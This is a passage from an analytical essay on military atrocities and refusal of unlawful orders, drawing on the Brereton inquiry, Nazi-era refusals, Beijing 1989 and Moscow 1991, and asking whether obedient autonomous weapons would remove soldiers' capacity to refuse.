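Brereton found no evidence that any subordinate who was told or encouraged to commit an unlawful killing had objected to it or even questioned it, whereas some men did refuse at My Lai and Józefów. But an inquiry that starts from killings will tend to miss the refusals that worked, because if a trooper talked his commander out of shooting a prisoner, there was no death to investigate and perhaps no rumour.

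Replacing soldiers with machines would plainly help prevent blooding, because machines don't need the initiation that these killings were meant to give the soldiers who carried them out.

### How much the officers knew

Brereton placed responsibility for the murders overwhelmingly on a small number of patrol commanders and their protégés. He found no evidence that officers at troop level or above knew about the murders or were recklessly indifferent to them. He said that blaming the murders mainly on poor command would be "a gross distortion".

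Troop commanders usually watched from a distance, for sound tactical reasons, and could not see what happened inside the compound. They were on their first tour with the task group, while their patrol commanders were far more experienced and did much of the planning. Officers who tried to regain control were ostracised, and their own superiors often failed to support them.

But Brereton's account also contains evidence that is hard to reconcile with that generous conclusion. By late 2012 or 2013, officers at troop level, and possibly at squadron level, suspected or knew that soldiers carried throwdowns, weapons to plant on the dead. The officers understood this as a way to avoid questions about lawful shootings. An officer who knows that his men do this also knows that he can't trust their reports of who was armed. Brereton thought that few people could have imagined elite soldiers committing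 murder. That may be true, but such disbelief lets a practice like this continue.

Oversight was weak too. Investigators tended to treat Afghan complaints as insurgent propaganda or attempts to get compensation, and looked for evidence to refute them. Staff officers routinely embellished reports so that headquarters would not ask questions. Legal officers explained what a report had to contain to show that a shooting had followed the rules, and patrols learned what to write. Most of these officers didn't know they were hiding murders.

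David Whetham, a British professor of military ethics who wrote an annex to the report, puts more weight on the conditions that senior officers created, including "inappropriate metrics of success imposed from above" that warped behaviour in the task group. He also doubts that a few bad soldiers can be the whole explanation, because individual character alone would not easily explain why the problem grew. The evidence does not suggest that soldiers were murdering prisoners when the deployment began in 2007. Standards eroded over several years, and the killings probably peaked in 2012 and 2013.

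The two views are compatible. A sergeant can be guilty of a murder that his superiors made easier by rewarding kills, believing every report and repeatedly sending the same small group of men back to Afghanistan.

### Prosecutions

Brereton recommended that the police investigate 36 matters involving 19 people. By late 2026, two veterans were facing murder charges and neither had been convicted.

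One is Oliver Schulz, a former SASR soldier accused of shooting an Afghan man, Dad Mohammad, three times in the head in a wheat field in May 2012. KIOS's *Australia charges ex‑soldier with 5 war‑crime murders in Afghanistan* (2026) notes that he has pleaded not guilty. The other is Ben Roberts-Smith, Australia's most decorated living veteran, whom police arrested on 7 April 2026 and charged with five counts of murder. They allege that he shot unarmed detainees or had subordinates shoot them in his presence.

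Roberts-Smith denies it. "I didn't bloody murder anyone," he said in a radio interview that The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime'* (2026) reported in October. He had already lost a defamation case against newspapers that accused him of war crimes. The judge in that case found in 2023, on the balance of probabilities, that he had unlawfully killed four non-combatants, but a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The criminal case was due back in court in December, according to UA.News' *Roberts-Smith says lawsuit cost Stokes over $30m*, which summarises reporting by the broadcaster ABC.

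Prosecutors have good reasons to move slowly. Brereton expected difficulties because witnesses who spoke to him under compulsion might refuse to speak to the police, and because other countries' prosecutions over Afghanistan had met political and popular resistance. But soldiers also learn from the delay, and a man who shot a prisoner in 2012 would have faced no consequences for at least a decade.

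### How permission becomes custom

Whetham explains the Australian killings using three reasons people normally follow rules. They believe the rule is right, they expect others to disapprove if they break it, or they fear punishment. He illustrates the first with drivers who feel justified in ignoring a sign to slow down for a traffic queue that has already cleared.

All three had weakened in parts of the task group. Some soldiers thought the rules on using force and handling detainees were wrong for the job. In some patrols, the people whose opinion mattered most approved of the killing or led it. Soldiers who wrote the reports themselves had little reason to expect punishment.

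Commanders can do much the same damage by measuring success in enemy dead. This gives soldiers a reason to count dead villagers as enemies and officers a reason not to check, even if nobody wants a massacre. At My Lai, Charlie Company had reported 90 Viet Cong killed by 8.40 in the morning, and Bravo Company later claimed 38, few if any of whom were guerrillas.

A British inquiry, the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, is hearing similar claims that SAS soldiers executed 80 or more unarmed Afghans between 2010 and 2013. The Week's *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback* reports that several senior officers had feared the regiment was "being driven by kill counts". Former SAS members call the inquiry a witch hunt, and it has not yet reached conclusions. It has published a report by Alan Pughsley, a former police chief, who found the original military police investigation poorly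 led and under-resourced. The inquiry's *Press release for Alan Pughsley report* states that he made no finding that unlawful killings occurred.

In her work on rape in war, the political scientist Elisabeth Wood uses the term "practice" for violence that commanders tolerate but do not order, as distinct from violence that an organisation adopts as policy. A practice spreads within a unit as members copy and pressure each other. It differs from purely opportunistic violence because soldiers who have no private wish to take part may do so to fit in.

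Blooding fits the idea, although the army's own rules forbade it. It was a custom in a few patrols, where a junior soldier killed on the order of a man he dared not disobey. The same killing can therefore support the obedience account for a researcher who interviews the trooper, but look like indiscipline to a general who reads about it.

Wood's distinction also depends on what commanders knew, because they can't tolerate killings they don't know about. If Brereton is right that the officers didn't know, it was mostly other sergeants and corporals who tolerated the killings, and they are still superiors, at the lowest level of command.

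### Discipline in Sierra Leone

If violence spreads because nobody stops it, units with stronger discipline should commit less of it. The political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein tested this by surveying former fighters from Sierra Leone's civil war (1991–2002) and comparing how their units had treated civilians. Abuse was worst in units that had no effective way to punish their members, that attracted recruits with material rewards, and whose members came from different ethnic groups and so had fewer social ties through which to restrain one another. How contested an area was and whether fighters had ties to the local community explained much less.

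The finding is a problem for a simple version of the policy account. Valentino and Downes explain violence by what leaders want from a war, but in Sierra Leone much of the difference in abuse depended on whether leaders could control their fighters. The survey relied on fighters' own reports and measured abuse in general, including theft, so it is better evidence about opportunistic violence than about large massacres.

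It doesn't apply neatly to the Australian SASR. The regiment's troopers had passed one of the hardest selections in the army, were intensely loyal to each other and did what their patrol commanders told them. By most measures they were very disciplined, but that discipline served the patrol, and in some patrols it protected the killers.

A comparison within the Australian force better supports Humphreys and Weinstein. Brereton found a consistent pattern of misconduct in at least two SASR squadrons but none in the 2nd Commando Regiment, which served in the same war. He attributed the difference to the commandos' officers keeping practical command of operations, but admitted that the commandos might have kept their secrets better.

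### What the Red Cross studies add

The ICRC's 2004 study, *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, drew a similar lesson from research on combatants. It argued mainly that knowing the law, and even agreeing with it, does not make fighters obey it, and that what their group does and what their superiors order and punish matter more. It therefore recommended strict orders, training and sanctions over attempts to persuade each fighter morally. Brereton's evidence fits this argument, since every witness knew the rule about prisoners.

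The ICRC's 2018 sequel, *The Roots of Restraint in War*, looked at both armies and armed groups with looser structures. It gave more attention to informal norms, which fighters learn from each other through rituals, stories and initiations, and found that these norms can strengthen formal training or cancel it out. It also concluded that legal rules work better when fighters see them as part of their own identity, so that abusing a prisoner seems dishonourable as well as illegal.

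The two studies recommend somewhat different things. Stricter orders would have helped at My Lai, where Barker said nothing about protecting civilians. They would have done less in the SASR, where the written orders were already clear and the informal ones contradicted them. Brereton's recommendations are closer to those of the later study. He wanted soldiers from the units themselves to teach the causes of war crimes, and the army to promote soldiers who had exposed such crimes.

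One squadron commander had already insisted on proper standards in Afghanistan, and Brereton knew of no relevant misconduct under his command. Superiors let the regiment's sergeants and corporals nominate him for "Cock of the Year".

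## How often refusal has stopped an atrocity

Brereton found no subordinate in Afghanistan who had objected to an order to kill a prisoner, although the law required soldiers to refuse such orders and every witness knew that such killings were illegal. Whether replacing human soldiers would remove a useful check depends on how often refusal has saved the intended victims.

### The duty to disobey

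Ceccaroni's *Guilty of Obedience* describes three ways courts have treated subordinates who carried out criminal orders. One holds only the superior responsible, another never accepts an order as an excuse, and a compromise excuses subordinates who could not have known that the order was criminal. The tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo after the Second World War, and those for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, treated orders at most as a reason for a lighter sentence.

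The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is a compromise. Under Article 33, an order excuses a subordinate only if:

1. he had a legal obligation to obey it;
2. he did not know that it was unlawful; and
3. it was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the excuse of following orders covers only some war crimes. Ceccaroni thinks the excuse makes most sense when a subordinate cannot check what his superior knows. A gunner ordered to shell a building may have no idea whether it is a military target, but a soldier ordered to shoot a bound prisoner can see that the order is unlawful.

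Under Article 33, a soldier who carries out a manifestly criminal order is guilty of the crime himself. This amounts to a duty to refuse, though the article does not command anyone to disobey. Even Nazi Germany had a similar rule in Paragraph 47 of its military penal code, which made a subordinate liable if he knew that an order was intended to bring about a crime.

The duty to disobey illegal orders is hard to teach. Armies punish disobedience even over trivial matters because they want soldiers to obey at once under fire. Minow points out that telling soldiers to disobey illegal orders means telling them to question authority, which may undermine the rest of their training. She adds that serious abuses today more often follow from lax supervision and tacit encouragement than from explicit orders, so a soldier may have no order to refuse.

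The law can also expect people to refuse an order to kill at the risk of their own lives. Dražen Erdemović belonged to a Bosnian Serb unit that shot Muslim prisoners after the fall of Srebrenica in July 1995. He said that when he objected, his commander told him he could line up with the victims. In 1997 the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled that even a threat of death was not a complete defence for killing innocent people.

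### Germans who refused to shoot

German defendants after the Second World War often claimed to have faced the same choice. In *Those Who Said "No!"* (1988), the historian David Kitterman checked this claim against West German investigations of Nazi crimes. He found 85 cases in which one or more Germans refused to take part in killing civilians or Soviet prisoners of war, and no proof that any of them lost his life for it. The table gives the main consequences. Some cases appear in more than one row.

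| Consequence of refusing | Cases (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| Reprimand, or threats that superiors mostly did not carry out | 15 |
| Transfer to another unit or back to Germany | 14 |
| Demotion or no further promotion | 7 |
| House arrest or an investigation, later dropped | 5 |
| Posting to a combat unit as punishment | 3 |
| Concentration camp | 1 |

Several of the men who refused later received promotions. One of the three sent to the front died in action, as did many German soldiers who had never refused anything.

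An earlier German study by Herbert Jäger examined 103 refusals, including many of the same cases. Witnesses claimed that 14 of these had led to serious harm, such as a death sentence or a concentration camp. Some of these claims turned out to be false, and in other cases the man had suffered for a different reason. Deseret News' *Not all died for trying to protect Jews* reports that Kitterman eventually collected 135 cases without finding anyone who had died for refusing.

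Some of this evidence comes from the men themselves, who had good reason after the war to say they had refused. But defence lawyers, who had at least as strong a reason to find a man whom the regime had executed for refusing, never documented a case.

These cases are weak evidence of how common refusal was. Most people who avoided shooting left no record, including many of the men who slipped away at Józefów. Officers made up 57 of Kitterman's 85 cases, probably because they knew the rules and could appeal to superiors elsewhere. Only 15 of the 85 were recorded as considering the killings illegal, and six used their legal knowledge to avoid taking part. More gave reasons of conscience, and nearly half gave no reason.

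The Nazi authorities seem to have tolerated refusal as long as it did not spread. In November 1941 Klaus Hornig, a lawyer and police lieutenant, was ordered to shoot 780 Soviet prisoners in a forest between Lublin and Lemberg. He refused, then gathered his men and told them that shooting defenceless people was a crime. An SS and police court convicted him of undermining his troops' fighting spirit, and he spent the rest of the war in the Buchenwald concentration camp, though he kept his rank and pay. Kitterman thinks Hornig suffered for teaching his men that they could refuse, not for refusing himself. Even so, Kitterman goes too far when he concludes that the regime's powers of coercion proved ineffective in every case.

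### Whether the killing went on

None of Hornig's men fired, but his unit had to seal off the area while others did. Bernhard Griese, who commanded a police battalion near the Lithuanian border, also refused in 1941 when an officer of the SD, the SS intelligence service, asked him for men to shoot Jews. He forbade his battalion to help and travelled to Königsberg to get his superiors' support, which they gave in writing. While he was travelling, the SD shot all 365 Jews itself.

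In July 1942 Albert Battel, a German army officer in the Polish town of Przemyśl, and his commander closed the bridges over the river San to the SS. Battel then forced his way into the ghetto with his soldiers and moved 80 to 100 Jews who worked for the army into its headquarters. They escaped that round-up, but the army later had to hand them over to the SS. Himmler planned to arrest Battel after the war.

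Some refusals changed official policy, at least on paper. In the summer of 1941 a police officer telephoned his headquarters in Kraków to say that Globocnik had ordered him to execute Jews and Soviet prisoners. His superiors told him to refuse, because the Order Police were not the SS's hangmen. The headquarters' chief of staff testified in 1964 that the head of the Order Police and Himmler had agreed. Globocnik complained, and within two months the general who had backed the refusal was transferred to Prague. A year later Globocnik sent Battalion 101, an Order Police unit, to Józefów.

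The refusals that clearly saved lives tended to be small and quiet. One army officer told Jewish captives to escape while an SD officer was away, and the guards let them go because they assumed the two officers had agreed on it. Other men pretended not to notice women and children hiding. These people evaded the order without openly refusing it, which usually gave the organisers time to find someone else to carry it out.

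### How many people an order requires

A simple model shows why refusal so often failed. Suppose that the organisers have *N* people available, that a share *c* of them comply, and that the task requires at least *K* people. The order succeeds if:

*N* × *c* ≥ *K*

If the organisers need *K* of the *N* people available to carry out an order, refusal stops it only if the share who refuse is greater than 1 − *K*/*N*. The more people they have beyond the number they need, the larger that share must be.

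If 20% of a 500-man battalion refuse to kill 1,500 unarmed victims, 400 men remain. At nine victims per shooter, the highest rate suggested for My Khe, the killing requires 167 shooters. If another 100 men guard and escort the victims, *K*, the number of men needed, is 267, and the battalion has 133 to spare. About 47% of the men would have to refuse to leave it short.

Even then, the officers could take longer over the killing. If each shooter killed 18 people instead of nine, the battalion would need only about 184 men, and refusal would have to exceed 63%. The officers could also bring in another unit, as the SD in effect did when Griese kept his men out of the shooting. The victims could use the delay only if they had somewhere to go.

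The political scientist John Mueller uses similar reasoning about the genocide in Rwanda, in an article on ethnic war published in 2000. He supposes that there were 50,000 hard-core killers and that each murdered one person a week for a hundred days:

50,000 × (100 ÷ 7) ≈ 714,000 deaths

By his estimate, those killers would have been about 2% of Hutu males over the age of 13. Even if the other 98% had refused to kill, hundreds of thousands of people would still have died. Valentino argues more generally that a small group of leaders can carry out mass killing without active support from society. If they are right, mass killing can go ahead even when the great majority of a population is unwilling to kill.

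Mueller assumed the figure of 50,000, and Straus estimated about four times as many perpetrators. But Straus also found that most participants may have killed nobody, so a small core could still have committed many of the murders. A better objection is that the killers relied on other people to man roadblocks and point out where Tutsi were hiding. If those people had also refused, each killer would have found fewer victims. Widespread refusal to help might therefore save more lives than refusing to kill, though far more people would have to refuse.

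### Crowded capitals

Refusal has more effect when the intended victims are a large crowd in a city. A regime that wants to clear a capital has to hold many streets at once, in public, instead of killing its victims one truckload at a time, and the crowd may grow or fight back.

Suppose that 100,000 people fill the streets, that clearing them takes one armed man for every ten, and that the regime has 12,000 men within reach. It needs 10,000 of them, so it fails if more than 17% refuse, compared with 47% for the battalion. The ratio of one to ten is only illustrative, and a regime whose soldiers were prepared to fire into the crowd would need fewer men. Refusal matters most when the regime has few forces to spare, whatever the exact ratio.

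In Beijing in 1989, a general's refusal did not stop the killing because the regime had other troops to send. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, received an order on 18 May to lead his troops into the city and enforce martial law against student protesters, but he refused. People outside the Chinese system could not study his reasons closely until 25 November 2025, when a six-hour video of his court-martial appeared online. Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025) includes a translation of the indictment.

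According to the indictment, Xu objected that the national legislature and government should discuss such a serious use of the army, and that the order should not come from the Communist Party alone. He said that carrying it out might make him a criminal in history, and asked his superiors to "find someone else". Firstpost's *Trial video of Chinese general who refused to kill youths* (2025) reports that he told the court he had refused out of conscience and professional judgement. In the video he also argues that soldiers could not tell the students from the rest of the public.

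But under pressure from his superiors, Xu did pass the order on. He telephoned his army's political commissar, said he disagreed with the order and could not command, and left the others to decide who would. The leadership dismissed him on 23 May, and a court later sentenced him to five years in prison. The army went into Beijing under another commander on the night of 3 June and did some of the worst killing. Estimates of the total dead range from several hundred to several thousand.

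Zhou Fengsuo, the executive director of Human Rights in China, says the footage confirms there was opposition to martial law inside the army. It is strong evidence of Xu's own opposition. The prosecutors accused him of making the operation more difficult, but they had a reason to exaggerate the harm, and the indictment gives no example of a delay. More than ten armies sent troops, perhaps 200,000 men in all, and Xu commanded one of those armies. If the leadership needed 50,000 men, the operation could have gone ahead even if three-quarters of the troops had refused.

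In Moscow, by contrast, commanders' reluctance probably did prevent a massacre. On 18 August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, and the next day they announced that they had taken power and sent tanks into the capital. Tens of thousands of people gathered around the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The plotters planned to storm it on the night of 20 August, using paratroopers and the KGB's Alpha commando unit. Alpha's officers decided not to take part, other commanders stalled, and the assault never came. Three men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. On 21 August the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city. Accounts of who refused and when may be unreliable, because after the coup failed every officer had a reason to say he had opposed it.

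Refusal is harder to identify in Leipzig, where about 70,000 people marched on 9 October 1989. The East German government had publicly supported the killings in Beijing and assembled roughly 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen. Some militiamen did not turn up. The acting local party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, telephoned Berlin for instructions, got no prompt answer, and pulled his forces back. Historians have not found a written order to shoot, so Hackenberg may have made a decision his superiors had avoided rather than refused an order.

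In Tunisia, President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011, after weeks in which police shot many protesters. The army did not fire on the crowds. Popular accounts credit its chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, with refusing an order to shoot, but there is little evidence that Ben Ali gave him one.

| Place | Who held back | What the leaders did next | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 1989 | One army commander | Replaced him and sent in more than ten armies | Hundreds or thousands |
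| Leipzig, 1989 | Local officials and some militiamen | Accepted the retreat | None |
| Moscow, 1991 | The main assault unit and several commanders | Withdrew the troops | Three |
| Tunisia, 2011 | The army | The president fled | Hundreds, mostly before the army's choice mattered |

Whether a refusal prevented killing seems to have depended a great deal on the leaders' determination. China's leaders had more than two weeks between Xu's refusal and the killing, and they used the time to find another commander and bring in troops from distant provinces. The Moscow plotters lost their nerve within three days, and nobody in Berlin was willing to give Hackenberg a clear order. The position of the people who refused also mattered. The Moscow plan depended on Alpha, so the unit's refusal removed men the plotters could not easily replace, while Xu's refusal removed one general.

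These cases cannot show how often refusal works, because writers remember the successes. The Arab uprisings of 2011 are a slightly fairer sample. The armies of Tunisia and Egypt mostly held their fire, while those of Syria and Bahrain helped crush the protests. The armies of Libya and Yemen split, and in Libya the split led to a civil war. Refusal by part of an army can therefore turn a massacre into a war without saving many lives.

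### When refusal spreads

So far the model treats each person's choice as independent, but Milgram's participants were much more likely to stop when two other teachers had stopped first. Suppose that each refusal leads, on average, to *m* further refusals. If a share *r* would refuse on their own, the total share who refuse is:

*r* + *mr* + *m*²*r* + … = *r* ÷ (1 − *m*)

With *r* at 10% and *m* at one half, total refusal is 20%. In the capital, the regime can clear the streets with the 10,800 men it has when 10% refuse, but not with the 9,600 it has when 20% do. The battalion has far more men than it needs even with 20% refusing.

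The political scientists Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu explain why soldiers might influence one another even if none of them cares about the victims, an idea Lupu sets out in *Following orders*, published by OpenGlobalRights. A soldier's safest choice depends on what he expects the others to do. He may be executed if he holds his fire while his unit shoots, but if he shoots while the rest refuse, the regime may fall and its successor may put him on trial.

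The reasoning can be put in a simple form, which is cruder than their own model. Let *q* be the chance that the regime survives, *s* the punishment for refusing if it does, and *p* the punishment for shooting if it does not. A soldier who cares only about himself shoots if:

*q* × *s* > (1 − *q*) × *p*, which means *q* > *p* ÷ (*p* + *s*)

If the punishments for refusing and for shooting are equally bad, he shoots when he thinks the regime is more likely than not to survive. If the punishment for refusing is nine times as bad, he shoots even when he gives the regime little more than a one in ten chance. The more of his comrades he expects to obey, the higher he puts *q*, the regime's chance of survival. An army can therefore settle into either universal obedience or universal refusal, and a small event may tip it from one to the other.

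In *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, Dragu and Lupu argue that repression takes this form only when opposition has grown strong enough to threaten the regime. They expect the effect to be greatest in regimes between democracy and dictatorship. This condition rules out most of the atrocities that Kitterman studied. Nothing the policemen did at Józefów could have brought down the German government, so *q* was close to 1. Isolated villagers have to rely on soldiers' pity because, unlike a crowd that can overthrow a government, they give soldiers no selfish reason to refuse.

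An approaching defeat can give soldiers the same selfish reason to refuse. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn 2021) argues that legal limits work better when officials expect to be punished for abuses after the current ruler has lost power. Minow recounts how, in January 1945, with Soviet troops closing in, the Swedish diplomat Raoul Wallenberg warned the SS general August Schmidthuber that he would hang as a war criminal if he allowed the massacre of more than 60,000 Jews in the Budapest ghetto. Schmidthuber called off the attack. Historians dispute how much the warning influenced him, but the same threat would have meant little to an SS general in 1942.

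Rulers also know that disobedience can spread. Lupu notes that Saddam Hussein built several layers of security forces in Iraq, and that Bashar al-Assad housed Syrian officers together in a Damascus suburb, where outside messages were less likely to reach them. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* argues that security forces under a dictator's personal control are more likely to repress protest. In its model, personal control makes more soldiers comply and strengthens their belief that others will too.

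These models assume, rather than show, that soldiers reason in a certain way. Testing them is difficult because a ruler who expects his troops to refuse may never give the order. *Repressive agent defections* (2019), another formal model, likewise assumes that leaders need agents to carry out repression and must take into account that those agents may shirk. The expectation of refusal may therefore prevent some massacres without leaving any trace for historians to find. But an army that stays in its barracks has not necessarily refused an order, because rulers sometimes allow protest even when their security forces are reliable, as Slantchev and Matush (2019) point out in *The Authoritarian Wager*.

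### The American dispute over illegal orders

If refusal depends on what soldiers expect of one another, publicly reminding them of their duty might matter. Americans have been arguing about such a reminder since 18 November 2025, when six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds released a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders.

The video named no particular order. It appeared while officials, including the head of US Southern Command, were questioning the legality of military strikes on suspected drug traffickers at sea (Cole, 2026, *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly*). Courts were also hearing challenges to President Trump's use of the National Guard in Democratic-led cities. Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede* reports that Trump accused the six of seditious behaviour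 "punishable by DEATH". Prosecutors tried to indict them, but a grand jury declined.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth separately censured Senator Mark Kelly, one of the six and a retired Navy captain, on 5 January 2026 and moved to reduce his retirement rank and pay. Kelly sued. On 12 February Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the punishment, finding that Kelly was likely to show that it violated his right to free speech.

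Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026) describes the appeal hearing on 7 May. The government relied on *Parker v. Levy*, a 1974 Supreme Court decision upholding the conviction of an Army doctor who had urged soldiers to disobey orders to go to Vietnam. Its lawyer argued that the same restrictions on speech should apply to retired officers. Judge Nina Pillard replied that Kelly, unlike the doctor, had never urged anyone to disobey lawful orders, and that the duty he described is "taught at Annapolis to every cadet". The lawyer conceded that Kelly had not used such words, but said Hegseth could infer that he meant them. Two of the three judges sounded sceptical, while the third seemed to have some sympathy for the government.

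The injunction was still in force in mid-September, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026). When the lawmakers marked the video's first anniversary in November, Kelly accused Trump of threatening more members of Congress with prosecution, according to KJZZ's *Sen. Kelly marks 1 year since he told service members they can* (2026).

Both sides accept that soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but they disagree about whether a retired officer who reminds them of this is encouraging disobedience more generally. The government's concern has some basis, since Minow describes the same tension between obedience and independent judgement. But soldiers can refuse together only if they know that others recognise the same duty, and a government makes that harder when it punishes people for stating the duty. Nobody has shown that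 the video led any service member to refuse an order.

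## What changes when obedient machines replace soldiers

Any of the men who refused to shoot at Józefów or Krucha might have panicked, looted or taken revenge on another day. An army that replaces its soldiers with machines loses both the refusals to kill and crimes like these. Supporters of autonomous weapons, such as Arkin, think civilians would gain far more than they lost.

### Arkin's six reasons

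Arkin gives six reasons to expect that robots could one day treat civilians better than soldiers do:

1. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it need not shoot until it has identified a target with confidence.
2. Engineers can give it better sensors than a soldier's eyes and ears, such as radar that works through walls.
3. It can operate without the anger, fear and frustration that cloud soldiers' judgement.
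4. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to fit new information into a story one already believes. Arkin notes that this may have contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by an American warship, the USS Vincennes, in 1988.
5. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
6. In a mixed team, it can monitor everyone's conduct and report violations.

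Better sensors and faster processing would mostly prevent mistakes, while an atrocity is deliberate. They also don't require a machine to pull the trigger, since a soldier could use the same radar. Monitoring doesn't require an armed machine either. In the 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour, but an unarmed camera could also record it. The case for replacing soldiers to prevent atrocities therefore rests mainly on machines' lack of emotion.

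Most of Arkin's evidence is about human failings. He lists eleven explanations that military writers have offered for war crimes. About half concern the soldiers' state of mind or inexperience, such as revenge after heavy losses, frustration, contempt for the enemy, youth, and pleasure in killing. The others mostly concern the organisation, such as rapid turnover of commanders, unclear orders, staff shortages, and pressure to produce a high body count. A robot would not get frustrated, but an officer under pressure to produce a high body count could still use it to do so.

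Arkin also presents reluctance to kill as a shortcoming. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, in which only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have long doubted these figures, but if they are even roughly right, the reluctance that makes soldiers less effective may also protect people they should not shoot.

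Arkin doesn't expect robots to behave perfectly, only better than soldiers. *Robots and Respect* calls this use of human conduct as the standard a crucial step in the debate. Arkin says it is too early to tell whether his project will succeed. He also wants to give robots an "ethical governor", software that would block unlawful attacks, so the robot he hopes to build is not an obedient machine. But a government could buy the robot without the governor, and that robot would still feel no anger.

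### Whose motives matter

Arkin borrows a list of twelve reasons why people kill civilians in war from the humanitarian scholar Hugo Slim. Some are emotional, such as revenge and the desire to dominate. Others are strategic:

- punishing a population to make it comply
- gaining an advantage in the war
- compensating for military weakness
- killing people who might become fighters later

The list also includes genocidal thinking and the belief that a group must be sacrificed for a greater good. Arkin says all these ways of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence, and that armed robots need not and should not have them.

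This may be true of the robots, but civilians wouldn't necessarily be safe from these motives, because a motive can cause a killing even if the killer doesn't share it. Stalin feared that former kulaks would help an invader, which is close to the motive for killing potential fighters in advance. The NKVD officers who shot them could follow a list and an order without sharing his fear, and so could an obedient machine.

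Revenge and the pleasure of killing are often motives of the person holding the weapon. Replacing that person with a machine removes the motive, unless whoever controls the machine shares it. Arkin's inference therefore holds for roughly the motives that the passion account emphasises, but not for those that the policy account emphasises, which probably produced most of the victims.

Some defenders of autonomous weapons supply the best argument against the claim that replacing soldiers with machines takes passion out of killing. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller rejects the objection that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. He argues that they don't make such decisions, because they only carry out targeting rules that people have programmed. When an autonomous weapon kills, "a human has decided to kill".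 If Heller is right, that person's hatred, fear or ambition can be behind the killing, just as it could be if they had sent soldiers.

Christof Heyns, in his United Nations *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), states the advantage more carefully than Arkin does. He writes that robots would typically not act out of revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice or fear, and that they do not rape. He says they would not intentionally make civilians suffer, for example through torture, "unless specifically programmed to do so". He adds that people remain in a "wider loop" because they set the machine's goals and decide whether to activate it.

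The exception for programming covers every case in which a government wants to kill civilians. Heyns concluded that states should suspend work on such weapons while the international community decided how to regulate them.

### Five routes to atrocity

Replacing soldiers affects each of the main routes to atrocity differently. The table assumes an obedient machine that works as its controller intends.

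| Route | What the machine removes | What it keeps | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield frenzy | Panic and rage in the soldiers it replaces | The anger of commanders and of any soldiers still fighting | A risk of shooting people whose surrender it cannot recognise |
| Opportunistic violence | Rape, looting and killing for pleasure by those soldiers | Abuse by guards, occupiers and the machine's controllers | A way for a controller to abuse people from a distance |
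| Tacit permission | Subordinates who act on hints, and customs such as "blooding" | False briefings, loose definitions of the enemy, pressure for kills | Permission hidden in the machine's settings |
| Explicit order | Refusal, delay and deliberate misses | The order and the person who gives it | Immediate compliance, however often the order is repeated |
| Policy needing many hands | Much of the need to recruit, persuade or threaten killers | The leaders' goals and fears, and the need to find the victims | Leaders who can kill without wide cooperation |

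Machines would help most in preventing frenzied killing, but even there they might create a new danger. Heyns warns that a robot would have difficulty telling whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering. Soldiers in a forward panic kill such people, and a robot that kept firing because it could not recognise raised hands would kill them too, without rage. Programmers could make the robot stop whenever it was uncertain, since it has no life to protect, but an army might not accept a weapon that enemies could disable by pretending to surrender.

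How much machines reduce opportunistic violence depends on which soldiers they replace. Drones that attack vehicles don't prevent rape by the troops who occupy a town. Heyns expected robots to take on particular tasks alongside soldiers at first, so many of the people who commit such crimes would still be there.

Soldiers can quietly evade explicit orders by missing on purpose or pretending not to see a child they were told to find. These small evasions tend to get less attention than open refusal, and replacing soldiers with obedient machines would eliminate them.

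Whether machines would reduce the number of dead depends on how many victims each route produces. Suppose that 20 people die through orders and policy for every one who dies through frenzy or opportunism, a ratio chosen only for illustration. Machines that prevented all the killing from frenzy and opportunism would save one victim in 21. If they also made ordered killing 5% more common, the total would be:

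20 × 1.05 = 21

Suppose killing from passion and killing under orders cause the same number of deaths. Obedient machines that ended the first kind would save no lives overall if ordered killing doubled.

If no one had refused in a massacre like Józefów, few more people would have died. Obedient machines could add more deaths by carrying out massacres that leaders don't order today because they expect their troops to refuse, but nobody can count those.

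### Permission in the settings, and the claims about Gaza

An obedient machine cannot act on tacit permission, so a commander would have to put his wishes into an instruction that investigators could find. But he would not need to write "kill the villagers". He could define the enemy broadly, accept a low level of certainty that a person belonged to it, and allow many bystanders to die with each target. Each choice would look technical, but together they could permit a massacre.

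Claims about Israel's war in Gaza, which began after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, show how such settings might work. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him about a system called Lavender, which used artificial intelligence to estimate how likely a resident of Gaza was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. According to the officers:

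1. They often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man.
2. They did this although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.
3. In the early weeks of the war, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

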